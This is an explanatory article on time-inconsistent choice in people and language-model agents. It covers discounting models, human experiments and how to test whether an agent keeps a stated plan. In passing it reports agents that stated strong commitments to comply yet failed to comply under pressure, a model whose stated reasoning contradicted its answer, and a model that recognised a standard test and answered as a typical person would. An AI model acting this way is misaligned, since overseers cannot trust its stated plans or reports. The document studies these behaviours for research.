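# Do language-model agents keep their plans when an earlier reward becomes available?

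## What does it mean for a later choice to contradict an earlier plan?

An intertemporal choice is a choice between outcomes that arrive at different times, such as a small payment this month or a larger one next month. Decisions to save, study, diet or invest all have this form. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) traces the study of these choices in economics to an 1834 book by the Scottish economist John Rae. Much of the later work concerns people's tendency to plan to wait for the larger reward and then take the smaller one when it becomes available.

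The same question arises for language-model agents. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue the text it receives; ChatGPT runs on one. An agent runs a language model in a loop so that it can read observations, reason in text and take actions over many steps. It may decide early in a task to save part of its budget, then have a chance to spend that money immediately hundreds of steps later.

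An agent's plan is what it says or writes, before a choice arrives, that it will choose. Its executed choice is the action it takes when the choice arrives and has consequences in its environment. An agent is time-consistent if its executed choice matches its plan, provided that it has learned nothing relevant in between. Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, gave the problem its modern form. He imagined a person who picks the best spending plan for the years ahead and remains free to revise it. He concluded that the person will generally depart from the plan, even if everything they expected comes true.

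Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2023) point out in *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models* that behaviour does not reveal a plan that was never carried out. Someone who sees only that an agent took the smaller reward cannot tell whether it had planned to wait or had planned to take that reward all along. Showing that an agent broke its plan therefore requires a record of both the plan and the later choice, and many studies have only one of these.

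### Three formulas for the value of a delayed reward

Suppose an agent can have 100 tokens of a play currency in month 3 or 120 in month 4. The agent states its plan in month 0 and can choose again in month 3. Whether it keeps the plan depends on how it discounts delay, which the literature models mainly with three formulas.

The exponential formula is V = A × δ^D, where V is the reward's value to the agent at the time of the question, A is the amount, and D is the delay in months. The discount factor δ (delta) is the share of value that remains after one month of delay. With δ = 0.95, a reward loses 5 percent of its value for each month of waiting, and that 5 percent is the discount rate. Paul Samuelson proposed this formula in 1937, and it is the standard model of discounting in economics.

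Psychologists have mostly preferred the hyperbolic formula, V = A/(1 + kD), which Frederick and colleagues credit to Richard Herrnstein and James Mazur. The number k sets how steeply value falls with delay. In this formula, the discount rate falls as the delay grows. With k = 0.3, the first month of delay removes 23 percent of a reward's value, while the fourth month removes 14 percent of what is left.

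In the quasi-hyperbolic, or beta-delta, formula, a reward available now has its full value, V = A, and a reward delayed by one month or more has the value V = β × δ^D × A. The factor β lies between 0 and 1 and applies once to any delayed reward, however long the delay. If β equals 1, the formula reduces to the exponential one. If β is below 1, the agent has present bias, meaning that it gives extra weight to rewards available now, beyond its steady discounting of delay.

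| Agent | Month 0: the 100 | Month 0: the 120 | Month 3: the 100 | Month 3: the 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.95 | 85.7 | 97.7 | 100 | 114.0 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.3 | 52.6 | 54.5 | 100 | 92.3 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.7, δ = 0.95 | 60.0 | 68.4 | 100 | 79.8 |

All three agents plan in month 0 to wait for the 120. In month 3 the exponential agent still prefers to wait, but the other two take the 100. Switching between the same two dated rewards as time passes is called a preference reversal.

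The hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic agents switch at different times. In month 2, with the smaller reward still a month away, the hyperbolic agent values the 100 at 76.9 and the 120 at 75.0, so it already prefers the 100. The quasi-hyperbolic agent values them at 66.5 and 75.8 and still plans to wait. It switches only when the 100 is available immediately. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, think this second pattern is closer to human psychology, since on their view the bias is towards "now" and nearly everything else is secondary. They concede that little evidence compares the two formulas directly.

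The example implicitly assumes that each token gives the agent one unit of value on the day it arrives. O'Donoghue and Rabin stress that all of these formulas discount utility, the benefit a person gets, based on when the person gets it and not on when payments arrive. Suppose the agent can borrow tokens at 5 percent a month. It can wait for the 120, borrow 100 in month 3 if it wants to spend then, repay 105 in month 4, and keep 15, so taking the 100 would be a mistake whatever its β. For a language model, it is unclear what, if anything, corresponds to spending and enjoying tokens. If tokens only add to a score that someone reads at the end of the task, the act of claiming them is the only immediate thing about month 3. A value of β that a researcher fits to such choices describes a pattern in them, but does not necessarily measure a pull towards gratification.

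### Why impatience alone does not break plans

An exponential agent with δ = 0.8 is far more impatient than the one in the table. In month 0 it values the 100 at 51.2 and the 120 at 49.2, so it plans to take the 100. In month 3 it values them at 100 and 96, so it takes the 100. This choice gives up 20 tokens but is consistent with the earlier plan.

When three months pass, an exponential agent's value for each reward rises by the same factor, 1/δ³, so the ratio between them stays the same. For the agent with δ = 0.95, the 120 is worth 1.14 times as much as the 100 in both month 0 and month 3. Strotz proved that if the weight on a future date depends only on how far away it is, discounting at a constant rate is the only kind under which an agent always keeps its plans. Under any other rule, the relative weight of some pair of dates changes as they come closer.

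Present bias does not guarantee a broken plan either. In the example, a reversal requires δ to be above 100/120, or 0.833, so that the agent plans to wait, and β × δ to be below 0.833, so that it later takes the 100 instead. With δ at 0.95, β must be below about 0.88. At the same δ, an agent with β = 0.9 values the 120 at 102.6 in month 3 and waits despite its bias. An agent with β = 0.7 and δ = 0.8 is impatient enough to plan from the start to take the 100. Both agents keep their plans, so a test with a single pair of rewards can easily miss present bias.

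### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

Much of the human evidence for reversals comes from questions asked in a single sitting. People say they would prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but $100 now to $110 tomorrow. Researchers infer that the same people would switch to the $100 when day 30 came. Frederick and colleagues note that this inference depends on an assumption about how preferences carry over from one date to the next, which cannot be tested in a single sitting.

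Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separated the properties that the inference treats as one. Three decisions about the tokens show the difference. In month 0, the agent chooses between 100 now and 120 in a month. It also plans whether to take 100 in month 3 or 120 in month 4. In month 3, it actually chooses between 100 immediately and 120 a month later.

Stationarity means that the two answers from month 0 agree, because delaying both rewards equally does not change which one the agent prefers. Time invariance means that the agent answers "100 now or 120 in a month" the same way in month 0 and in month 3. Time consistency means that the agent's later choice matches its plan. Halevy proved that any two of these properties imply the third. For the three questions, this follows almost immediately, because if the first answer matches both the second and the third, those two must match each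 other.

| Agent | Month 0: 100 now or 120 in a month? | Month 0, plan: 100 in month 3 or 120 in month 4? | Month 3, executed choice | What holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.95 | 120 | 120 | 120 | All three |
| Present-biased, β = 0.7, δ = 0.95 | 100 | 120 | 100 | Time invariance only |
| Exponential, δ = 0.95, doubts the payer until month 3 | 100 | 120 | 120 | Time consistency only |
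| Exponential, δ = 0.95 in month 0 but 0.8 in month 3 | 120 | 120 | 100 | Stationarity only |

The agent in the third row initially thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the payer is a fraud. It therefore values every promised payment at 0.7 of the usual amount but values tokens in hand in full, so in month 0 it gives the same answers as the present-biased agent. When the payer produces the 100 tokens in month 3, the agent stops doubting the payer, values the promised 120 tokens at 114, and waits as planned. Halevy suggests this kind of distrust as one explanation for why some people look present-biased in a single sitting but still keep their plans.

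The fourth row adapts a counterexample from Frederick and colleagues. The agent discounts at a constant rate on each date, so it has no present bias, but the rate changes between the dates and its later choice contradicts its plan. Its month-0 answers give no sign that this will happen. The same pattern occurs in people. In Halevy's main experiment, 61 students made later choices that departed from their earlier ones, and 25 of them had given stationary answers at the start. The pattern could also occur in a language model, whose answers can shift as text accumulates in its context.

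Schwarz, in *Time consistency and stationarity*, argues that time invariance requires more than stable tastes. His example is someone who likes wine now and then but not every day. She had none yesterday and will have none tomorrow, so she wants a glass today. She will have wine in nine days, so she wants none in ten. When the tenth day comes, she still wants none. Her preference about each day stays the same, but she violates both stationarity and time invariance because what she wants on a day depends on the days around it. Similarly, an agent whose token account is empty in month 0 and full in month 3 faces two different choices, even if the offers are worded identically.

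Exponential discounting is only one of the ways an agent can be time-consistent. Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, observe that an agent keeps its plans under any discount function if its earlier and later selves agree on the weight of each calendar date. This is compatible with Strotz's theorem, which covers only weights that depend on distance from the present. Millner and Heal, in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, make a similar point about groups, whose joint preferences can be time-consistent if they are not time-invariant.

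### Naive and sophisticated agents

A present-biased agent's plan in month 0 depends on how it expects to choose later. A naive agent wrongly expects to keep its plan. In month 0 it values the earlier reward at 60.0 and the later one at 68.4, so it says it will wait. In month 3 it values the earlier reward at 100 and the later one at 79.8, so it no longer prefers to wait. Collins, in *Sophisticated present bias*, describes this method as reasoning forward, in which the agent picks the option that looks best today and recalculates in the next period.

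A sophisticated agent foresees the temptation and reasons backward. It works out that in month 3 it will compare 100 with 79.8, and concludes that it will not wait for the 120. In month 0 it therefore plans to take the 100, and in month 3 it does so. Its plan and its choice agree, although it has the same β and δ as the naive agent, so comparing the two does not reveal the conflict. Ericson and Laibson suggest asking instead what the agent would like to choose at the later date, on the understanding that the answer does not bind it. The sophisticated agent would like the 120 but expects to take the 100.

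An agent that foresees abandoning its plan will behave differently if it has an option that lets it act on that forecast. If a third option offers 65 tokens in month 0, the naive agent turns it down because it values its plan at 68.4, and it ends up with 100 tokens in month 3. The sophisticated agent knows that its real alternative is the 100 tokens, which it values at 60.0, so it takes the 65 and finishes with fewer tokens despite its accurate forecast. This agrees with *Doing It Now or Later*, in which O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that when people must do a task exactly once, sophisticated people do it sooner than naive people with the same preferences. Acting sooner helps when the task is a chore but can hurt when it is a treat. A sophisticated agent may also pay to have the tempting option removed, which economists call a commitment device.

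Partly naive agents, who know they are biased but underestimate the bias, fall between naive and sophisticated agents. In the example, the agent's plan depends on whether it believes its β is above or below about 0.88. An agent with β = 0.7 that believes its β is 0.9 expects to value the 120 at 102.6 in month 3, so it makes the naive plan. If it believes its β is 0.8, it expects to value the 120 at 91.2, so it makes the sophisticated plan.

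*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes simulated agents that plan by predicting their own future actions. The naive agent predicts them as if it will always discount rewards by their delay from the present. The sophisticated agent predicts that at each future step it will measure delay from that step, as it actually will.

Plans can also fail this way in tasks that involve no waiting. *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2014) describes a naive agent that must cross a network by one of three routes, each with three steps. The steps take 16, 2 and 2 units of effort on the first route, 8, 8 and 8 on the second, and 8, 2 and 16 on the third. The agent counts the next step in full and all later steps at half. At the start, the routes seem to take 18, 16 and 17 units, so it chooses the second. The second and third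 routes share their first step. After that step, the rest of the second route seems to take 12 units (8 plus half of 8) and the rest of the third seems to take 10 (2 plus half of 16), so the agent switches to the third. It spends 26 units in total, compared with 24 on the route it had planned and 20 on the first route, which takes the least effort.

### The parts of a language-model agent

*Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) describes a planner as a series of selves, each of which decides for one period and then hands control to the next. This description is a metaphor when applied to people, but it is nearly literal for a language-model agent.

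At each step, the surrounding software gives the model a context, which is text containing its instructions, the latest observation and usually a record of what the agent has done so far. The model writes some reasoning and names an action, such as claiming the 100 tokens. The software carries out the action, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. The model's parameters normally stay the same between calls, so anything the agent carries from month 0 to month 3 must be in the text the model reads or in the surrounding software.

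Most agents also have memory and reflection. Memory consists of records of earlier steps that the software stores and later returns to the context. Reflection is a step in which the agent writes about its situation or past actions before it acts. Either may put an old plan back in the context. Reflection may also lead the agent to reconsider the plan, since an agent that compares the options again can reach a different answer.

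Models normally produce text by sampling, drawing each fragment at random from a set of more and less probable continuations. The same context can therefore yield "wait" on one run and "take the 100" on the next. This variation, with no change in what the model favours, is called choice noise. Evans and colleagues represent noise by a separate number, α, and make the probability of choosing an option proportional to e^(αV). With α set to 0.1, the exponential agent with δ = 0.95 plans to wait in 77 percent of runs and actually waits in 80 percent. If the two draws are independent, it plans to wait but then takes the 100 in about 15 percent of runs, and plans to take the 100 but then waits in about 19 percent. So an agent with no present bias would still break a fifth of its plans to wait. Noise can be distinguished from present bias because it produces switches in both directions, whereas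 present bias produces switches from the later reward to the sooner one.

Every turn of the loop also brings new text, and some of it may be a good reason to change course. Kleinberg and Oren contrast a person who joins a gym and then breaks a leg with one who simply stops going. Suppose the exponential agent planned to wait, but in month 3 it receives a message that the month-4 payment has a 30 percent chance of failing. The 120 is now worth 0.7 × 0.95 × 120, or 79.8, so the agent takes the 100. The agent with β = 0.7 arrived at the same values, and its log contains the same plan followed by the same choice. But the exponential agent has not contradicted its plan, because if asked in month 0 what it would do if the payment became that doubtful, it would have said that it would take the 100. Ericson and Laibson define consistency over conditional preferences of this kind, so a person who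 changes course because of a twisted ankle or a missing option can still be consistent.

When month 3 arrives, the plan may be in the model's context, in a stored note, or in outside code. If it is in the context, the model can reread the sentence it wrote in month 0, but contexts have a maximum length, and in long tasks the software often cuts or condenses the older part. If the plan is in a note, the choice depends on whether anything retrieves the note and whether it is accurate. If the plan is in outside code, such as an automatic claim on the 120 tokens that the agent scheduled in month 0, the scheduler carries out the plan and the model never has to make the later choice.

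The plan may also be unavailable to the model, because the session in which the agent stated it has ended and the month-3 call contains only the offer. If the agent waits, it has reached the same answer twice, which shows a stable valuation but doesn't show that it can follow a plan. If it takes the 100, its choice differs from the earlier plan, but the model had no access to that plan. The mismatch alone cannot separate present bias from noise or from a difference between the two prompts.

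## How can one test whether an agent keeps its plan?

To show that an agent broke its plan, a researcher has to record the plan, bring the agent to the date of the choice without giving it a good reason to change its mind, and record what it chooses. Researchers have run experiments like this on people since at least the 1990s. No one appears to have published such an experiment on a language model choosing between two dated rewards, so the human experiments are the only direct benchmark.

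### The direct test

With the 100 and 120 tokens from the earlier example, the test has six steps.

1. The researcher places the agent in a simulated environment with a calendar, a token account and a payer that has already made several payments on time.
2. In month 0, the agent says whether it will take 100 tokens in month 3 or 120 in month 4. This answer is its plan.
3. The agent predicts what it will actually do when month 3 comes.
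4. The software advances the calendar to month 3. Meanwhile, the agent does unrelated work that leaves its balance, the payer's record and the uses of tokens unchanged.
5. The agent receives the same offer in the same words, with the calendar now showing month 3.
6. The agent calls a function that either pays out the 100 tokens or locks in the 120 for month 4. The researcher records the call, which is the executed choice.

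The agent has to be able to carry out the plan. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines agents that promise to do something at a time when they will no longer be running. An agent could never keep such a promise, so the promise is no evidence of how the agent weighs rewards. In the token test, the agent should know in month 0 that the software will call it again in month 3.

The prediction in step 3 helps show whether the agent is naive or sophisticated, but it may contain little self-knowledge. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that language models' statements about themselves are generic. One of the study's prompts gives a model the exact situation it will face and asks it to predict its own outcome. This prompt would also suit step 3. If a different model predicts the agent's choices equally well from the same information, the agent's prediction probably reflects general expectations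 about language models. Making a prediction may also make the agent more likely to fulfil it, so some runs should omit this step.

The question should be worded the same way each time because models can reverse a preference when only the form of the question changes. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* reports 25,920 calls to four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The models often picked the safer of two gambles when asked to choose, yet put a higher price on the riskier one. An agent that states its plan as a price in month 0 and picks from a menu in month 3 could therefore seem to break its plan only because the form of the question changed.

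A model's reasoning also doesn't reliably show what it will choose. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes a run in which Qwen3-4B, a small open model playing the role of a heroin user, wrote that it would prefer $14 today and then answered "LATER". In another run, a model chose to wait 117 days for $54 when it could have had $54 immediately. Including a few offers with no gain from waiting would reveal agents that answer without comparing the rewards.

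When people choose twice between the same rewards, researchers must also decide which choice to pay for. Halevy considered three options. Paying for both choices lets people even out their income by choosing differently each time. Paying only for the later choice, without telling people in advance that they will choose again, may make them doubt the experimenter. Paying for one choice at random lets them treat the two as a single gamble. Halevy used random payment in his main experiment and an unannounced second choice in a follow-up, with similar results. However, Reddinger (2025) found far greater present bias in choices about work when a choice was certain to take effect, so random payment may hide some of the bias.

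A researcher can avoid this problem with an agent by copying its context in month 0. In some copies the month-0 answer is binding, and in the others only the month-3 choice counts. Every copy receives accurate instructions. The binding answers show what the agent would like to happen in month 3, and the other copies show what it does when it is still free to choose.

### Asking about near and far dates in one sitting

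Most tests of models ask a second question in the same sitting instead of having the model choose again later. One question offers a choice between two near dates, and the other a choice between two far dates. If the answers don't match, the researcher infers that the model would abandon a plan to wait. Much of the research on people uses the same method.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) uses this comparison, with the model answering on a seven-point scale. It counts the answers as hyperbolic discounting if the model leans towards the smaller reward in the near case and the larger one in the far case. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) put the sooner reward one month away in every question to keep present bias out of its estimates of GPT's discount rate. Both studies record what a model says it would choose, but they don't test it again at a later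 date, so they can't compare its plan with a choice it carries out.

In Halevy's main experiment, 66 of 117 students gave matching answers about near and far payments of around $100, but 25 of them later departed from their earlier choice. The other 51 gave answers that did not match, and 15 of them later chose consistently. Predicting each student's consistency from the single sitting would therefore have been wrong for 40 of the 117, or about a third.

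Questions asked in one sitting are still useful because they take few resources and can show whether the word "now" changes a model's answers. But they don't test what an agent does after hundreds of steps of other work.

### The closest experiments on language models

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses rewards closest to those this test needs. At each of 20 steps, an agent can either claim one point and end the episode or defer. It receives two points if it defers to the end. The task records the agent's choices, but the agent never states a plan, so one can't tell whether an agent that claims the point at step 12 changed its plan or intended to claim it then from the start.

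*Towards Human-Like Interaction* (2026) compared what agents expected to do after reading a scenario with what they later did. In 83 complete sequences, the study classified each agent as having kept its core choice, adjusted how it carried the choice out, or changed it. The scenarios did not offer rewards at specified times. The agents also received new information before they acted, so a changed choice could have been a sensible response to that information.

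In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), agents first stated how committed they were to complying, then faced pressure not to comply. A judge rated every statement at 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, but the agents still failed to comply in 6.2 percent of runs with GLM, 5.5 percent with DeepSeek and 2.9 percent with Gemma. This is evidence that a strong statement does not guarantee the action. However, nearly all the statements were equally strong, so they could not help predict which runs would fail. The direct test would have the same weakness if every agent planned to wait. Offering a range of later amounts, including some too small to be worth the wait, would avoid this.

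### What longitudinal tests show about people

The best-known test on humans uses work instead of money. *Working Over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2013; published in a journal in 2015) describes a seven-week experiment run in 2012 with 102 people at the University of California, Berkeley. The participants did two tedious jobs, transcribing blurry Greek letters and completing rows in the game Tetris. Each task took a little under a minute.

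In week 1, participants divided tasks between weeks 2 and 3. The terms varied, so that each task done in week 2 removed between half a task and one and a half tasks from week 3. In week 2, they made the same decisions again without seeing their earlier answers. They knew that the experimenters would carry out one randomly chosen decision, with a 10 percent chance that it came from week 1 and a 90 percent chance that it came from week 2. Everyone who completed the study received $100 in week 7, so the decisions affected when people worked but not what they earned.

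The test therefore recorded both a plan and a later choice with consequences. The 80 people in the main sample initially assigned an average of 26.59 tasks to week 2, but when week 2 arrived they assigned 24.12, about 9 percent fewer. Augenblick and colleagues used these decisions to estimate β for effort at 0.888, with a standard error of 0.033.

The same people showed much less present bias about money. They divided $20 between two dates three or six weeks apart, and when the sooner date was the present, they received cash on the spot. The estimate of β was 0.974 across all delays and 0.988 for three-week delays alone, the latter not statistically distinguishable from 1. A person's present bias about money was almost unrelated to their present bias about work (correlation −0.05).

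Many participants leaned in the opposite direction from the average. For work, 56 percent had an estimated β below 0.99, but 29 percent leaned towards doing more when the day came. For money, 33 percent had an estimated β below 0.99 and 17 percent leaned the other way.

The experiment also tested whether present bias explained the revisions. In week 4, participants could make it likely that their earlier decisions would count instead of their later ones. When this commitment was free, 59 percent chose it, but almost nobody would pay more than 25 cents for it. Those who chose it had earlier cut their immediate work by 3.58 tasks on average, compared with 0.89 among the others. Random error would not explain why the people who revised more also preferred to restrict their later choices.

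Halevy doubts that the contrast between work and money is as clear as it seems. Participants made their first decisions about work in the laboratory and their later ones online, and the earlier and later decisions were not equally likely to count. This difference in odds could have made their choices inconsistent. He notes that when Augenblick and colleagues removed it in a replication, the change in planned work was significant only at high interest rates.

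Halevy's own test, which used only money, gave a weaker result. Students chose between a payment and a larger one a week after it, first four weeks in advance and again when the sooner payment was immediate. Of the 61 who changed their answers about payments of around $100, 37 moved towards the sooner payment and 24 towards the later one, a difference that is not statistically significant. Between 48 and 60 percent of the students were time-consistent, depending on how strictly Halevy read their answers.

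Later studies do not settle where present bias appears. In *Present Bias in Choices over Food and Money*, Danzer and Zeidler (2024) analysed 3,666 choices of lunch that people then ate in a college canteen. They found no time inconsistency at the level of whole meals, although food is a reward that people consume immediately. In *Revising Commitments*, Giné, Goldberg and colleagues (2016) let people in rural Malawi revise earlier decisions about when to receive money. The researchers randomly assigned how close the first payment date was, and revisions towards the present were more common when it was closer. They were also more common among people who had seemed present-biased in an earlier survey.

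Casari and Dragone (2015), in *Choice reversal without temptation*, recorded people's plans and tracked whether they carried them out. Reversals were widespread, and impatience and present bias did not explain all of them. Frequent reversals by a language-model agent would therefore not show that it has present bias.

The estimates also affect which rewards a test should offer. An agent with δ = 0.95 and the β of 0.888 that Augenblick and colleagues found for effort would value the 120 tokens at 101.2 in month 3. That is more than the 100 it could take then, so it would wait as planned. It would break a plan to wait only if the later reward were between about 105.3 and 118.5 tokens. If the reward were smaller, the agent would plan from the start to take the 100, and if it were larger, the agent would wait despite the bias. With the β of 0.974 for money, the range is only about 105.3 to 108.1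 tokens.

A test that offers only 100 or 120 tokens could therefore miss present bias as strong as that of the average participant at Berkeley. Lists like Halevy's can detect smaller changes. His students compared $100 with later amounts that rose from $99 to $110 in steps of a dollar, and he recorded the amount at which they began to prefer waiting. If an agent begins to wait at 106 tokens in month 0 but only at 118 in month 3, the difference measures the change, even if the agent's answers about 120 tokens stay the same.

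### Separating broken plans from noise

The share of broken plans is not enough to show that an agent's preferences changed, because an agent whose answers vary at random will also break some plans. Suppose an agent picks the later reward 80 percent of the time, both when it plans and when it chooses, and the two answers are independent. In 16 percent of runs (0.8 × 0.2), it plans to wait and then takes the sooner reward. In another 16 percent, it plans to take the sooner reward and then waits. It therefore contradicts its plan in 32 percent of runs without any present bias.

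Now suppose that the agent still plans to wait 80 percent of the time but picks the later reward only 60 percent of the time when it chooses. With independent answers, 200 runs would on average give these counts:

| | Takes the later reward | Takes the sooner reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned to take the later reward | 96 | 64 | 160 |
| Planned to take the sooner reward | 24 | 16 | 40 |
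| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

The paired test, known as McNemar's test, uses only the 88 runs in which the agent switched. If the agent favoured the later reward equally often at both dates, about 44 switches would go each way. Instead, 64 went towards the sooner reward and 24 towards the later one. The test statistic is (64 − 24)² / (64 + 24), or about 18.2. Noise alone would produce an imbalance this large less than once in 10,000 experiments.

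The difference between the numbers of the two kinds of switch always equals the number of runs multiplied by the fall in the share of "later" answers, whether or not the answers are independent. Here it is 200 × (0.8 − 0.6), or 40. A researcher who wants to know only whether the agent has become less patient can therefore ask for plans in one set of runs and choices in another. To test whether the plan influenced the choice, the researcher needs to ask for both in the same run. If the agent rereads its plan and follows it, there should be far fewer contradictions than if the answers were independent.

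A fall from 80 to 60 percent could also occur because the agent's answers have become more random, perhaps because its context is longer. Randomness pulls any share towards 50 percent. The researcher can check for this with a less attractive later reward that the agent plans to take only 20 percent of the time. In month 3, more randomness should raise that share, perhaps to 40 percent, while present bias should push it below 20 percent.

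Two hundred runs of one prompt can measure precisely how a model responds to that prompt, but the result may depend on an irrelevant detail, such as which reward is listed first. *EconEvals* (2025), which asks models to choose between money now and more money later, repeats each question 20 times and reverses the order of the options in half of the repetitions. The direct test could do the same in months 0 and 3, and repeat the whole procedure with different wordings, amounts and kinds of unrelated work.

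### Rival causes and the controls that isolate them

A significant shift towards the sooner reward shows that something changed between the plan and the choice, but several causes other than present bias can produce such a shift. The table gives the pattern each cause predicts and the comparison that would best reveal that cause.

| Cause | Predicted pattern | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Present bias | Switches from later to sooner when the sooner reward is immediate | Add a delay to both rewards in month 3; the switches should stop |
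| Choice noise | Switches in both directions, equally common if the noise is stable | Ask the same question many times in fresh instances |
| Forgetting | More contradictions, in both directions, when the plan is out of context | Show the plan in some runs and hide it in others |
| Drift | A change that grows with the context, even when both rewards are in the future | Ask for plans and choices at equal context length |
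| Miscalculation | Mistakes about particular amounts or delays at either date | State the interest rate |
| Distrust | A preference for tokens in hand over promised tokens | Put both rewards in a locked account that the agent can inspect |

The most direct check for present bias is to delay both rewards. In month 3, the researcher offers some copies of the agent a choice between 100 tokens in month 4 and 120 in month 5. The agent with β = 0.7 from the earlier example would take the 100 if it were available immediately, but it waits for the 120 when both rewards are delayed. An agent without present bias whose δ has fallen from 0.95 to 0.8 during the task values the delayed rewards at 80 and 76.8, so it still takes the smaller one. Its preference changed because δ fell, not because the smaller reward became available immediately.

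A fresh instance is a new copy of the model that receives the month-3 offer without the text accumulated during the task. Suppose agents choose to wait 80 percent of the time when they plan, but only 60 percent of the time at the end of a long task. If fresh instances also wait 60 percent of the time, the accumulated text is unlikely to have caused the drop. If they wait 80 percent of the time, something in that text has probably changed the agents' choices.

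The researcher can also equalize context length by giving some agents a long stretch of unrelated work before they state their plan, so that the plan and the choice both follow a similar amount of text. If length causes the shift, these agents should already be less likely to plan to wait. If immediacy causes it, they should still plan to wait but then take the 100 when it becomes available. Experiments on goal drift also use long tasks, to test whether agents move away from their instructions.

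Showing the agent its plan in month 3 tests whether it had forgotten what it intended. An agent with stable values can forget its plan and still make the same choice, because it can work out the same answer again. But without the plan's influence, its later answer depends less on its earlier one, so contradictions become more common in both directions. If showing the plan reduces these contradictions, forgetting was probably part of the problem.

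However, an agent may follow a visible plan merely because it tends to continue the text in front of it. Similarly, Halevy hid his students' earlier answers partly because people may repeat an answer to avoid seeming inconsistent. The runs with a hidden plan are therefore better for testing whether the agent's preference changed, and those with a visible plan for testing whether it follows plans.

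An agent that miscalculates can look impatient, so miscalculation is easy to overlook. The agent may not notice that waiting one month for 120 tokens instead of taking 100 is a 20 percent return. To test for this, the researcher can state the rate in the offers in months 0 and 3. If the agent then stops switching, it probably had trouble comparing the rewards rather than waiting for the later one.

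Distrust is harder to separate from present bias. An agent that thinks any promised payment has a 30 percent chance of failing takes the 100 in month 3, just like the agent with β = 0.7. Adding a delay to both rewards does not distinguish them, because both rewards are then promises and both agents wait. If the tokens are already in a locked account that releases them automatically, the distrustful agent should value the 120 at 114 and wait, while the present-biased agent should still take the 100.

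Experiments with people suggest that this control matters. Augenblick and colleagues note that inconsistency about money almost disappears on average in studies that closely control the reliability of payments and the trouble of collecting them. They also describe an experiment by James Andreoni and Charles Sprenger in which people preferred a guaranteed early payment to a later one with an 80 percent chance of arriving. When the chances were 50 percent for the early payment and 40 percent for the later one, people appeared more patient, even though the later payment was still four-fifths as likely as the early one.

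Mistaken expectations can also break plans. In *Why Do We Procrastinate?*, Breig, Gibson and Shrader (2020) studied people who plan too much work because they underestimate other demands on their time. Participants split tasks between that evening and a later day, and could revise the split when evening came. A week later, some received a record of how much work they had postponed and how accurately they had predicted their bedtimes.

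After seeing this record, people who had been too optimistic should make more realistic plans and postpone less, while people who had not recognised their present bias should want to commit themselves in advance. Breig and colleagues found both responses. Of those who had changed their plans, they classified 25 percent as inconsistent because of discounting, 39 percent because of beliefs and 21 percent because of both; the remaining 15 percent fitted neither explanation. In a comparable control, an agent would see a record of its earlier runs before making a new plan.

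Strack and Taubinsky (2026) raise a more general problem in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*. If people receive information between the plan and the choice, a researcher can usually explain a revision as a reasonable response to that information. Under the paper's assumptions, the choices alone rule out this explanation only if people always reverse their earlier ranking, which is rare. Researchers can rule it out in more cases if they measure how much people would give up to get one option instead of the other.

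Simulations have an advantage here because the researcher controls nearly everything the agent reads between months 0 and 3 and can inspect it afterwards. The researcher can also ask the agent at both dates how many tokens it would give up to swap one reward for the other. But the agent may treat apparently irrelevant text as information about the rewards. If its unrelated work includes a story about a bankrupt bank, the agent may reasonably become less willing to wait for a payment.

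### What "now" means to a language model

In the Berkeley experiment, "now" meant that participants received cash before they left the laboratory. Augenblick and colleagues paid this way because some earlier experiments had treated a payment that reached a mailbox by 5 p.m. as immediate. An agent in a simulation learns that it is month 3 from the text in its context. It has not waited three months, and the next model call may come less than a second after the previous one.

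Models are also poor at estimating how long their own work takes. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, had four models estimate how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks, then timed them. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the actual duration, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. Both models' estimates tended to rise with the actual times (correlations of 0.55 and 0.35, respectively), but those of two smaller open models had no significant relationship to them.

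Models were no better at comparing the durations of tasks. Garikaparthi chose 11 pairs in which the task with the harder label took less time. GPT-5 identified the slower task in only two of the pairs, which suggests that it judged duration by apparent difficulty. Models also could not reliably recall durations. GPT-4o typically estimated 42 seconds for responses that had taken 8 seconds. In longer tasks with tools, it reported "30 seconds" for work that had taken 10 minutes.

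Garikaparthi attributes these errors to missing information. A model can learn from its training text how long tasks take people, and its prompt can include the current time, but it has no direct access to its own speed or to the time that passes while it writes. The models tested are more than a year old, and an agent that can call a clock or read timestamps in its tools' output has better information. Even so, the results give no evidence that an agent reading a clock experiences a longer interval as a longer wait.

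For an agent, "now" could be defined by the date in the text, the number of steps before a reward arrives, or the actual time on a clock. These normally change together, but a researcher can vary them separately. In one version, the 120 tokens arrive at the next step, which is dated a month later. In another, they arrive after 50 more steps on the same simulated day. If the agent takes the 100 tokens only in the first version, it is responding to the stated date. If it takes them only in the second, it may be responding to the number of steps, including the risk that the task will end before the reward arrives.

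A test's wording may prompt a human-like answer. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model answered questions about receiving up to 20 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks, then explained its answers. It wrote that it had no inherent sense of time or use for money, but that it had recognised a standard test of discount rates and aimed to answer as a typical person would. It cited the economist David Laibson's work on hyperbolic discounting.

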